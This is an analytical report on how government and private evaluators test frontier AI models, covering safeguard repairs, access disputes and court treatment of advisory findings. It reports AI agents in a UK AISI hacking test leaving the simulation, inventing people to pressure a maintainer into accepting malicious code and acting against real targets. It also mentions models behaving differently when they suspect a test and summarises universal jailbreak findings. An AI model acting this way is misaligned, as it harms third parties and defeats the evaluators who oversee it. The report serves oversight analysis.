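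Findings from government testers don't oblige a developer to fix anything. The AI Security Institute says it works with developers both to inform governments about the risks and to help companies strengthen their security. It can still inform governments if a company ignores every finding.

### What a developer gains

Developers have plenty of machine-learning experts. Haven noted that leading AI researchers in the private sector can earn nearly $1 million, far more than government agencies typically pay. But developers lack knowledge of weapons, intelligence work and state-backed hacking, much of which is classified.

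Nuclear weapons are the clearest case, because a company can't easily work out alone which questions about them are dangerous. Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear arsenal, on a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons. *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*, published by Anthropic, reports that the company already uses the classifier on conversations with its Claude models. Anthropic also planned to share the approach with other developers through an industry body.

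Testing also makes a developer more credible. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that outside assessments help validate the company's safety claims, protect against blind spots and foster trust. A developer can gain some of that trust just by announcing that a government has tested its model. It gains more by announcing that it fixed faults the government found, which may be why developers make such announcements. This gives it a reason to fix the faults, since announcing unfixed ones would be less attractive.

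### The documented repairs

The fastest repair on record was to ChatGPT Agent. In July 2025, the American centre found two previously unknown faults that could have let a skilled attacker take over a user's session and impersonate the user on other websites. The centre's demonstration attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the faults within one business day of hearing about them.

The centre had received early access to learn how the product worked, but it ran the attack tests on the released version. The quick repair is therefore evidence about testing after release. It was also an easy case, because the fault endangered OpenAI's own customers.

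According to OpenAI, the centre's staff at first thought the faults were useless to an attacker. They kept working until they had a working attack, which gave OpenAI a much stronger reason to act quickly. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* attributes the initial judgement to OpenAI's engineers instead. That version would make a better case for outside testing, because the developer would have dismissed a real danger, but it doesn't match OpenAI's own post.

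Before releasing ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI repaired faults that UK AISI had found while testing for biological misuse. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (17 July 2025) describes four rounds of testing and patching. The institute found seven "universal" attacks, which defeat the safeguards across many different harmful requests. The early rounds used an older model, but the attacks also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI patched all seven and promised to give the institute the updated system for more tests.

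By September, OpenAI said it had received more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports from UK AISI, including on GPT-5. Some led OpenAI to change the product, some to change how it enforced its rules, and some to train its classifiers further. The company said it had "triaged" the reports, which means sorting them by urgency, but it didn't say how many of the vulnerabilities it had fixed.

Anthropic's post from the same day gives no totals, but it describes a more ambitious change. British and American testers examined several versions of the classifiers that protect Claude, including before the release of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They found a universal attack that evaded the company's usual detection methods. Anthropic restructured the safeguard to address the whole class of weakness instead of blocking only that attack. It also patched several other faults, and was still using another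 universal attack to improve its defences when it published the post.

There is less evidence about repairs after the summer of 2025. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that UK AISI found dozens of vulnerabilities, a figure that comes from the UK science department's annual report for 2025–26. This suggests the institute kept finding faults after that summer, but the figure doesn't show how many were fixed. The best-documented repairs are therefore more than a year old and concern models that the companies have since replaced.

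### Did the repairs work?

The British tests of OpenAI's safeguards are unusually good evidence of influence because UK AISI tested again after the company made its changes. OpenAI reports that UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end. The institute could still find universal attacks, but finding them took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned an ordinary user who tried the same thing.

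That is a real improvement but not a complete fix. UK AISI has not contradicted this account, and its website links to both companies' posts and welcomes them. This supports the account somewhat, but an institute that depends on developers' goodwill would be unlikely to publicly dispute a flattering description of its work.

There is also a little independent support. Md Raz, a doctoral student at New York University who studies AI and security, told CyberScoop that commercial models had become harder to misuse with each release. He couldn't say how much of this was due to government testers.

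Models that suspect a test may behave differently during it, which makes even a clean second result harder to interpret.

OpenAI might have found the faults without the government testers, because others were also testing its systems. Sixteen people with relevant doctorates submitted 179 sets of conversations with ChatGPT Agent, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal threshold for biological risk. OpenAI patched these or decided on review that the content was acceptable. FAR.AI, a research organisation, found three partial weaknesses in 40 hours of testing. In all, OpenAI counted more than 5,000 hours of testing across three campaigns on its biological safeguards.

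UK AISI reported faults that OpenAI thought worth fixing, so its testing probably helped. How much it helped is unclear, because OpenAI doesn't say whether other testers reported the same faults. The institute also had inside information that would have helped any competent team. In the tests described in the system card, it used specific biological questions supplied by OpenAI, so it may have missed dangers that OpenAI hadn't thought of.

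A better safeguard on one model may not reduce the danger for long. The AI Security Institute found that two recent models that anyone can download were about as good at hacking as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Users can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model. The institute's comparison doesn't cover biology, but if the gap there is similar, a repaired safeguard would help for only several months unless somebody also finds a way to limit the downloadable models.

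### How much did the changes cost?

Fixing a fault in a day is much easier for a company than giving up a product, so sorting the changes by difficulty shows how much visible influence government testers have had.

| Change | Main cost to the developer | Public example after a government test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patch | Engineers' time | OpenAI's repairs to ChatGPT Agent |
| Added or rebuilt safeguard | More engineering, running costs and wrongly blocked users | Anthropic's restructured classifiers |
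| Delayed release | Lost sales and a lead for rivals | None |
| Release abandoned | Much of the investment in the model | None |

The drawbacks of a safeguard are larger than they may look. In a deliberately difficult test of the monitor for ChatGPT Agent's biology conversations, just over a third of what it flagged fell outside the categories it was meant to catch. OpenAI accepted that its safeguards would sometimes block harmless uses. The nuclear classifier also belongs on this part of the scale, although Anthropic developed it with government experts rather than in response to a fault they had reported.

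Public evidence shows that developers have rebuilt safeguards after government testers found faults, but not that they have delayed a model's release. Governments may still have caused delays that the public doesn't know about, because a developer doesn't have to explain why a launch slipped. However, testing that starts months before release should make delays less necessary. UK AISI has also disclaimed responsibility for release decisions since its founding, so it may never have asked for a delay.

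Developers sometimes accept more expensive changes when the warning comes from inside the company. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee answers to the board of the nonprofit foundation that oversees the business. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes trial evidence in which Zico Kolter said the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had met no resistance. Kolter, who also co-founded Gray Swan, added that the committee's requests for more data had caused other delays.

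A government tester's awkward question could hold up a launch in the same way without anyone recording the delay or crediting the tester.

In July 2026 OpenAI also described suspending a model in limited use by its own staff after they noticed failures that the company's existing tests had missed. According to *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company then created new tests, improved the model's training and added monitoring of its behaviour over whole tasks.

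A developer can also restrict a release instead of delaying it. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic limited Claude Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations. A British finding can't have prompted that decision, because UK AISI hadn't received the model.

Developers may take internal warnings more seriously because the committee has real authority, or because staff understand the product better. The difference may also arise because government testers mostly look for faults that a patch can fix. Developers can usually fix a way around a safeguard with a technical change, but they may have no such fix for a model that is too capable to release safely.

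The repairs were also consistent with promises the developers had already made. OpenAI had classed ChatGPT Agent as potentially dangerous in biology, and its policy then required safeguards that sufficiently reduced the risk. Releasing the product with seven ways around those safeguards was hard to reconcile with that policy. A finding may therefore have more influence when it shows that a company is breaking its own rule. If so, it would be a problem for evaluators too when developers weaken their safety promises.

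### Private evaluators inside the companies

Tests shortly before release miss much of what can go wrong. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, argues that some of the worst risks arise while a developer is still training a model or using it internally. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. Apollo's main example is an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The fault arose too early in development for tests of the final version to catch it. The example is a good one, although Apollo had an interest in the argument because it was trying to become an evaluator that works inside developers.

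In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing "employee-like access". He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon made a similar promise. The two companies have interpreted their promises differently.

Six staff from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, now work at Anthropic with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious users or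 competitors, so it shows outsiders the evidence and lets them publish their conclusions. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

On 5 November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It did so to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. The study includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss.

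METR still disagreed publicly with Anthropic, its host. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers can see the disagreement but can't judge who is right. The findings have also prompted calls for new regulation, so they may influence legislators before they change anything at Anthropic.

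OpenAI announced its arrangements on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four assessors, which can publish independently, but it can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Their assignments are narrower than METR's at Anthropic:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to undermine human control. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly.
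- METR will look for undesirable behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. It also intends to test the company's monitors.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked much like contract work.

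OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The confirmation requirement protects readers from unsupported rumours, but it also lets OpenAI decide whether some of its employees' warnings become public.

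Critics say this falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Even Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

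The new terms are still better than some earlier ones. When METR previously evaluated a model for OpenAI, the company had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR said OpenAI's review had not changed METR's conclusions, but warned the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

Gyges (2026) objects more broadly, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it gives METR and that some METR staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies. Amodei's comparison to bank supervision makes the arrangement look stronger than it is, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. But METR contradicted Anthropic within weeks of the arrangement starting, which is at least some evidence of independence. Anthropic also announced the arrangement so publicly that ending it over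 a critical report would be embarrassing.

Government evaluators could borrow some of the private evaluators' terms. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's terms in much more detail than was made public about the 2024 US agreements. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and can refuse requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. Transluce takes no payment beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap because the risks Apollo worries about arise from internal use.

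Transluce has no authority of its own, but it will send its complete, unredacted findings to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which has already delayed the company's models. It can also bring the committee disputes about access. UK AISI or CAISSI could ask for the same arrangement without any new law, and a finding that reached the committee before a launch would have a better chance of leading to more than a patch.

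## How can a government AI evaluator lose its access or its independence?

A government evaluator can't report findings to a developer's safety committee if it never receives the model. In 2026 UK AISI lost early access to at least one important American model, while its American counterpart, now called CAISI, kept its access but largely stopped publishing results. An evaluator can lose influence when a developer refuses access, when a government intervenes, when the public stops hearing its findings, when it depends too heavily on the companies it examines, or when its own mistakes damage its credibility.

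### Early access in 2024

UK AISI announced in February 2024 that it had begun testing models before release. That spring, the press reported that three of four leading developers had not given the institute the early access it had asked for. The companies' pledge of access was voluntary, so they could fall short of it without penalty or explanation.

The problem eased within months. In November and December 2024, UK AISI and its American counterpart published joint pre-release evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. It isn't clear what changed the companies' minds, or whether they had ever meant to refuse access rather than delay it. For an evaluator, a delay past the launch has much the same effect as a refusal, because the test can no longer influence the launch.

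### The White House and the British testers

In 2026 the obstacle to access was the American government. On 2 June, President Trump signed an order asking developers to voluntarily submit new models for safety testing for 30 days before general release. Lobbying had reportedly cut the period from 90 days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by the British defence think tank RUSI, explains that the order also gave the US government access before any other "trusted partner".

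Ten days later the administration blocked foreign access to Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic responded by suspending them for all customers. Keir Starmer, then the British prime minister, asked for an exemption. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* cited one source who put the chance of special treatment at zero. The administration later lifted the restrictions, and by late July UK AISI was testing Mythos 5.

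On 1 September Anthropic released the next version, Claude Mythos 5.1, to approved partners only. Kelly (2026) reports in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic had not given the model to UK AISI, the first time it had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. Anthropic said in its announcement that only "a set of US organisations" could use the model for now and that it was working with the US government to widen access.

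At first, Anthropic seemed to have refused to submit Mythos 5.1 to the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported that UK AISI had tested OpenAI's new Astra model that same week, which made Anthropic seem like the exception. The Cabinet Office said only that the institute continued to work closely with companies, including Anthropic. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported that others in Britain feared Washington alone would end up reviewing the most advanced models.

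On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day. A senior American official said the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model".

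The reason makes some sense, because a model that is good at hacking can find weaknesses in a government's networks, and any government would want to find its own weaknesses before others do. It is weaker for models already on public sale. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, linked the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the two companies had launched two days before the news broke. By then UK AISI could have bought access to them like anyone else, although not to the versions with reduced safeguards that testers often use.

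Anthropic appears to have complied with the White House's request, at least for Mythos 5.1. OpenAI's response is less clear, because neither company would discuss it. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) calls the request an order and says it prompted Anthropic to hold back Mythos 5.1. That is plausible, but the model came out three weeks before the request became public, and nobody has published when the White House first made it.

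Whether it was an order or a request may have mattered little in practice. The same administration had cut off Anthropic's foreign customers in June, so the company had good reason to take a request seriously.

The case therefore probably had more to do with government pressure than with a developer's refusal. British ministers need to know which they face, because a developer acting on its own might give way to criticism or decide that it wants the free testing. Criticising Anthropic would have achieved little if the US government had made the decision.

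Meanwhile, UK AISI reported on 28 September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took unauthorised hacking steps in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. It could not test Mythos 5.1 after release in the same way, because Anthropic wasn't selling that model to the public. When a developer restricts a release, an evaluator that doesn't test the model beforehand may never get to test it.

### Why did Washington change its mind?

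On 11 October, 17 days after the request became public, the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had reversed it. Developers could again give Britain early access without coming into conflict with the administration, according to a Reuters summary in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The disruption had lasted about 40 days, counting from the release of Mythos 5.1.

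The only published explanation, which Butcher takes from the *Telegraph*, is that Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, had lobbied privately. This may well be true, but it is also the version most flattering to the British government, and Starmer's lobbying in June had seemed to be making no progress.

American testers may also have finished with the September models, which would have met the condition in the original request. Another possibility is that the White House had less reason to keep an ally's testers away because it wanted more scrutiny of AI companies. On 9 October its new AI task force told developers that they must report security incidents.

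The reversal allowed developers to give early access again but didn't require them to. By late October, UK AISI was comparing Mythos 5 with newer models, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). UK AISI could have tested the newer models after their release, so the comparison doesn't prove that pre-release testing had resumed.

### CAISSI's lost leaders and missing reports

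In April 2026 Collin Burns, an AI researcher, lost his job as director of the American evaluator after four days. According to Khanna (2026), a letter from the senior Democrat on a House committee on competition with China, many people believed this happened because the administration was hostile to Burns's former employer. The next director resigned after a few months. Since then the head of NIST, its parent institute, has also been the evaluator's acting director, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

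A long vacancy or a small budget can weaken an evaluator without any change to its formal duties. Long vacancies can weaken human rights commissions in the same way. CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what UK AISI gets. At private-sector salaries, that would pay for only about ten leading researchers, with nothing left for computers or other staff.

In June the administration told the centre, then still called CAISI, to stop publishing reports on the models it tested. The pause was supposed to last while officials carried out Trump's order of 2 June. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report, names the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, as one of the officials behind the instruction. It also says some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

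Officials were increasingly worried that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. This is a fair reason to keep some results secret, since a detailed report on a dangerous ability can show people where to look for it. But it doesn't justify withholding everything. In his letter, Khanna asked why the centre had stopped publishing information on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Publishing that information seems unlikely to help anyone build a weapon.

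Members of both parties objected to the halt. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, complained in a letter to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on 26 June (Budd, 2026). Khanna wrote to the commerce secretary in August, which is when ABC News says Congress's questions began. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) presented publication as a way to keep America's competitive edge over other countries. The halt was still in place in November, more than four months after Budd's letter.

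In July, UK AISI published a joint assessment with CAISI that found Kimi K3, a Chinese model, trailed the leading closed American models at hacking. The finding was useful, and also convenient for Washington. If an evaluator can publish only what its government is comfortable with, readers will reasonably wonder what the unpublished tests found.

An evaluator that no longer reports publicly keeps some influence. CAISSI was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies, so it could still report a fault privately and a developer could still fix it. But customers, staff and legislators can't react to findings they never hear about, and outsiders can't check whether the private reports lead to changes.

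### Would moving closer to the White House help?

In October, news broke of a plan for three senior CAISSI officials to report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A Commerce official said that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the centre. Reuters reported that a White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leadership needed to be closer to decisions on AI. Two former government officials told the Associated Press that by November CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

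Critics fear that the White House could politicise decisions about cybersecurity or biological weapons, or that officials could alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. Others think the move could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, according to ABC News.

The optimists have a point. CAISSI had limited independence to lose, because it was already part of the government and the commerce secretary could already rename it and change its mission. It also has an ally in the White House, which developers pay attention to, and few advisory bodies have an ally that powerful. If an informal White House request led Anthropic to withhold a model from British testers, another request might lead it to fix a fault or even delay a launch.

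But that influence would belong mainly to the White House. If CAISSI's staff found a serious fault, they would still have to persuade a political appointee to raise it with the company. One of the two men they would report to is Cairncross, who reportedly helped stop the centre's publications and whose office asked developers to withhold models from UK AISI. He may have had good security reasons both times. Still, his record suggests that officials would see the centre's findings sooner, while the public would see them later, if at all.

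So far the harm from CAISSI's move closer to the White House is easier to see than the benefits. The centre has lost two directors and most of its public output, and the extra money it hoped for hasn't arrived. It would be a sign that the optimists are right if the administration asked CAISSI to check whether leading companies are keeping to the voluntary safety pact they agreed with Trump in September. Trump asked them for "tremendous self-policing", and the administration hasn't said how it will monitor them. If CAISSI received that task, a larger budget and permission to publish the results, the move would have made it a stronger evaluator.

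### When the tests themselves go wrong

UK AISI damaged its own credibility in the summer of 2026. It regularly sets AI agents hacking challenges on simulated networks, and in late July some of the agents went beyond the simulation and acted against real people and organisations.

In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a publicly used software project. It invented people to pressure one of the project's maintainers to approve the code, but the maintainer refused.

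According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 such unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The institute found no resulting harm but acknowledged that in several cases only a person's vigilance had prevented it.

The activity began on 25 July, and security staff noticed it three days later. They stopped the tests and isolated the machines within about an hour of the alert. The institute also disabled its staff's access to the most capable models. It told OpenAI on 3 August, according to OpenAI (2026), and published its report the next day.

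The report openly describes the institute's mistakes. Staff had deliberately given the agents open internet access, a risk they had accepted with weaker models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Nobody was watching the tests live. The agents had no instructions about what not to do online, and errors in some tasks led them to believe they couldn't succeed within the rules.

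Other parts of the report are more favourable to the institute that wrote it. They describe the institute as "a capable organisation with strong safety practices" and say the incident happened in "a controlled evaluation". The second description is questionable, because agents in the test contacted strangers under false names.

The affair seems unlikely to have been a stunt to advertise the power of the new models, because an institute would be unlikely to promote someone else's product by listing its own errors. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, some commentators had wondered whether it was a stunt.

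In response, UK AISI said its staff must now justify giving agents internet access instead of allowing it by default. It also said it would introduce live monitoring, limit in advance what an agent could do outside the task, and check that each task had a legitimate solution. It began auditing past tests for similar behaviour and planned an outside review by METR.

An outside source partly confirms that the institute has kept these promises. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says open internet access is no longer standard in the institute's hacking tests. UK AISI's own update on 1 October covered the security changes it had made and the work that remained.

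UK AISI doesn't seem to have lost OpenAI's cooperation over the accident. OpenAI thanked the institute for its partnership, and within about a month the institute was testing the company's Astra model. It would also have been hard for developers to respond harshly. Irregular, a private tester, had just told OpenAI that a mistake in its own set-up had let OpenAI's models reach the internet and break into a real website. OpenAI was still dealing with its systems' attack on Hugging Face as well.

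The accident may have mattered more in Washington. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) says the White House made the request while weighing the cyber risks of new models after a series of incidents. An official who wanted to keep those models from British testers could have cited the July accident, though whether anyone did is speculation.

### How far can an evaluator challenge the companies it depends on?

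UK AISI's July tests used versions of the models with some of the safeguards switched off, which only the developers could supply.

After the accident, OpenAI said it would review how it assesses outside testers' requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, what monitoring it expects, and when a test has to stop. The review is sensible after agents attacked real targets, but it also gives the company being tested more say over how the evaluator works. If a developer made its terms too strict, UK AISI would still formally have access, but its tests would find less. Outsiders would struggle to tell a sensible precaution from an excuse unless the evaluator published the requests the developer had refused, as Transluce plans to do at OpenAI.

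Dependence can also make an evaluator reluctant to contradict a company. There is some evidence that UK AISI has resisted this. On 23 October, less than two weeks after UK AISI reportedly regained early access, it and Anthropic published separate accounts of the July accident. They agreed that Mythos 5 had behaved more aggressively than the other models tested. But according to XenoSpectrum, they disagreed about whether newer models did better because training has improved or because they more often realise they are being tested. The second explanation would be bad news for Anthropic, because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test may not behave well in use.

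The outside review has a similar weakness. METR is well qualified to examine the accident, but by October six of its staff were working inside Anthropic, whose model caused most of the trouble, and Anthropic can end that arrangement. METR's judgement still has some value, since it has contradicted Anthropic in public before. A reviewer with no ties to any developer would be more convincing, if one with enough expertise exists.

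In the United States, the dependence is partly financial and political. In June, OpenAI called for CAISI to be strengthened, and by August it had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. OpenAI may simply want a competent tester whose approval is credible. But with $10 million and no permanent director, the centre can't easily risk losing such a large supporter, which is also one of the companies it has to test.

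## When do courts give weight to findings that bind nobody?

Courts don't need a developer's goodwill, so in principle they could give an evaluator's findings some of the force that the evaluator lacks. They have done something similar for ombudsmen. An English court ruled that a minister can reject an ombudsman's finding only for a good reason, and South Africa's highest court required a president to comply with the national ombudsman. But both rulings rest on duties specific to public bodies, so a finding about a private AI developer would have to come before a court in some other way.

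### The English test

From 1996 to 2004, British government leaflets encouraged people to stay in their company pension schemes. The leaflets did not warn readers that their pensions were at risk if a scheme wound up, according to Landmark Chambers' *R (Bradley and others) v Secretary of State for Work & Pensions*. One leaflet said the government wanted to remove "any worries" about the safety of these pensions. Some schemes then wound up without enough money, and in 2006 the parliamentary ombudsman found the leaflets misleading. The Department for Work and Pensions rejected the finding because it thought people should have looked for more detail than a short introductory leaflet could give.

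People who had lost pensions took the department to court in *R (Bradley) v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions*, which reached the Court of Appeal in 2008. The ombudsman argued that a minister had to treat her findings as correct unless a court quashed them, as Oxford University Press's *Chapter 13 notes on key cases* explains. The government argued that a minister could prefer his own view as long as it was rational.

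The court took a middle position. Sir John Chadwick, who gave the main judgment, reasoned that a minister answers to Parliament and must be free to explain there why he disagrees with the ombudsman. But Parliament had also given the ombudsman the job of deciding whether maladministration had occurred. A minister who rejects such a finding therefore needs "cogent reasons" beyond a preference for his own view.

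Under the government's test, the minister would have won because reasonable people can disagree about whether a leaflet is misleading. The court's test required him to explain why he rejected a conclusion that the ombudsman had reached after a proper investigation. The department couldn't do this for the leaflets, so the court held that rejecting the finding was irrational.

A year later, the High Court applied the test in a case about Equitable Life, an insurer whose policyholders had lost money. After a four-year investigation into how public bodies had regulated the company, the ombudsman found maladministration and recommended a compensation scheme. The government rejected some of the findings and offered discretionary payments instead of the scheme.

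*Equitable Members Action Group v Her Majesty's Treasury* (Carnwath and Gross, 2009) held that the cogent reasons test protected only the findings. The government could reject the recommendation as long as doing so was not irrational, the ordinary and much looser standard for official decisions. The judges added that courts should be cautious about intervening where public money is at stake.

They also listed what made these findings hard to reject. The investigation was complex, the ombudsman had taken expert advice, including from actuaries, and the public bodies had had plenty of chances to give their side. Rejecting a finding would be easier to justify if the ombudsman had made an error of fact or law, or if the government had done further work of its own. On this basis, the court decided that only some of the government's reasons were good enough.

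### What claimants gain by winning

Kirkham (2021), in *The ombudsman, accountability and the courts*, reviewed British case law up to the end of 2020 and found only four cases in which someone had challenged a public body for refusing an ombudsman's recommendations. Three of them eventually led to payments or other redress for large groups of people. In the company pensions and Equitable Life cases, the government didn't do everything the ombudsman had recommended, but it offered significantly more than before. Political pressure, as well as the rulings, may have contributed to the improved offers.

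In one of the four cases, Basildon council had refused to pay compensation that the local government ombudsman had recommended. The minutes, quoted in The National Archives' *Gallagher & Anor, R (on the application of) v Basildon District Council*, record a committee member warning that the council needed "a good reason" to reject the recommendation. The council gave no reasons in its decision. By contrast, in a 2014 case about a housebuilder, South Holland council had given adequate reasons for its refusal, and the court let the refusal stand.

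Some critics argue that these cases draw judges into politics. Kirkham replies that the South Holland case shows public bodies can still refuse, provided they engage with the ombudsman's findings. He wants legislation to make such claims a standard part of the system. His reply is convincing, but it also shows the limits of the test, because a public body with competent lawyers can write better reasons and refuse again.

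This is roughly what has happened so far in the dispute over women's state pension age. The government withdrew its first refusal during a lawsuit and refused again two months later. WASPI complains that some of the reasons in the second refusal were new and that the government had not raised them during the ombudsman's investigation.

The new lawsuit may also test the distinction between findings and recommendations. WASPI argues that the government needs cogent reasons to reject both the injustice the ombudsman found and the compensation she proposed. Under the Equitable Life ruling, the court should apply only the looser test to the rejection of compensation. WASPI can still argue that the refusal to pay was unlawful because it rested on an unlawful denial of injustice. In August 2026 it was still waiting for a judge to decide whether the case could proceed.

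Few people could afford to enforce a finding this way. WASPI's previous case cost it £364,506, of which it recovered £180,000 in the settlement. Its solicitors alone spent 782 hours on the case.

### South Africa's Public Protector

South Africa's national ombudsman is called the Public Protector. The interim constitution of 1993 empowered the office only to "endeavour" to resolve disputes, for example by mediation or advice. The final constitution of 1996 empowered it to investigate, report and "take appropriate remedial action". For almost 20 years it was unclear whether the last of these powers let the Public Protector give orders.

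The question reached the courts because of a dispute at South Africa's public broadcaster, the SABC. The Public Protector, Thuli Madonsela, found that a senior manager, Hlaudi Motsoeneng, had lied about his school qualifications, as he had admitted to her in an interview. The SABC hired a law firm to check her findings, and the broadcaster and the responsible minister preferred the firm's version to hers. Motsoeneng then became permanent chief operating officer without being interviewed for the job.

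The High Court followed the English approach and held that the SABC could reject the findings if it had rational grounds. In 2015 South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal disagreed. It held that the Bradley case was not a useful guide, because the English ombudsman can only report, while the South African constitution also lets the Public Protector take remedial action. It also held that if the SABC thought she was wrong, it should have asked a court to set her decision aside. The SABC could not set up a parallel investigation and choose the result it preferred.

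The Constitutional Court confirmed this in 2016, in a case about President Jacob Zuma's private home. The Public Protector had found that Zuma benefited from improvements there that had nothing to do with security, and had taken remedial action against him. The National Assembly voted to excuse him from complying, and an opposition party, the Economic Freedom Fighters, went to court.

In *EFF v Speaker of the National Assembly*, Chief Justice Mogoeng (2016) held that the Public Protector's remedial action bound the president. He argued from the constitution's wording that to "take" action is more than to suggest it, and that a remedy the wrongdoer can ignore is not "appropriate". He also argued that the constitutional requirement for the Public Protector to be independent and impartial would hardly matter if the people she investigated could disregard the result. Finally, he reasoned that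 anyone who objects to a decision with legal force has to challenge it in court, because otherwise they are taking the law into their own hands.

Mogoeng held that whether a step the Public Protector takes is binding depends on its language, its context and the problem it addresses. Sometimes mediation or a recommendation is the appropriate remedy, and then the recipient only has to consider it properly.

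The court decided that the constitution had authorized this particular body to make binding decisions, a power most ombudsmen lack. The case is therefore weaker support for advisory bodies than it first appears, because the court wasn't giving extra weight to a recommendation.

The importance of the wording became clear in April 2026, when the Constitutional Court of South Africa ruled that the South African Human Rights Commission cannot issue binding directives. People living on Doornhoek farm in Mpumalanga had complained in 2018 that a company, Agro Data, and a man named Francois Boshoff were restricting their access to water from a borehole. The Commission investigated and later asked the courts to declare its directives binding (Constitutional Court of South Africa, *Case CCT 150/24*, 2026; GroundUp, *Constitutional Court rules Human Rights Commission cannot issue binding directives*).

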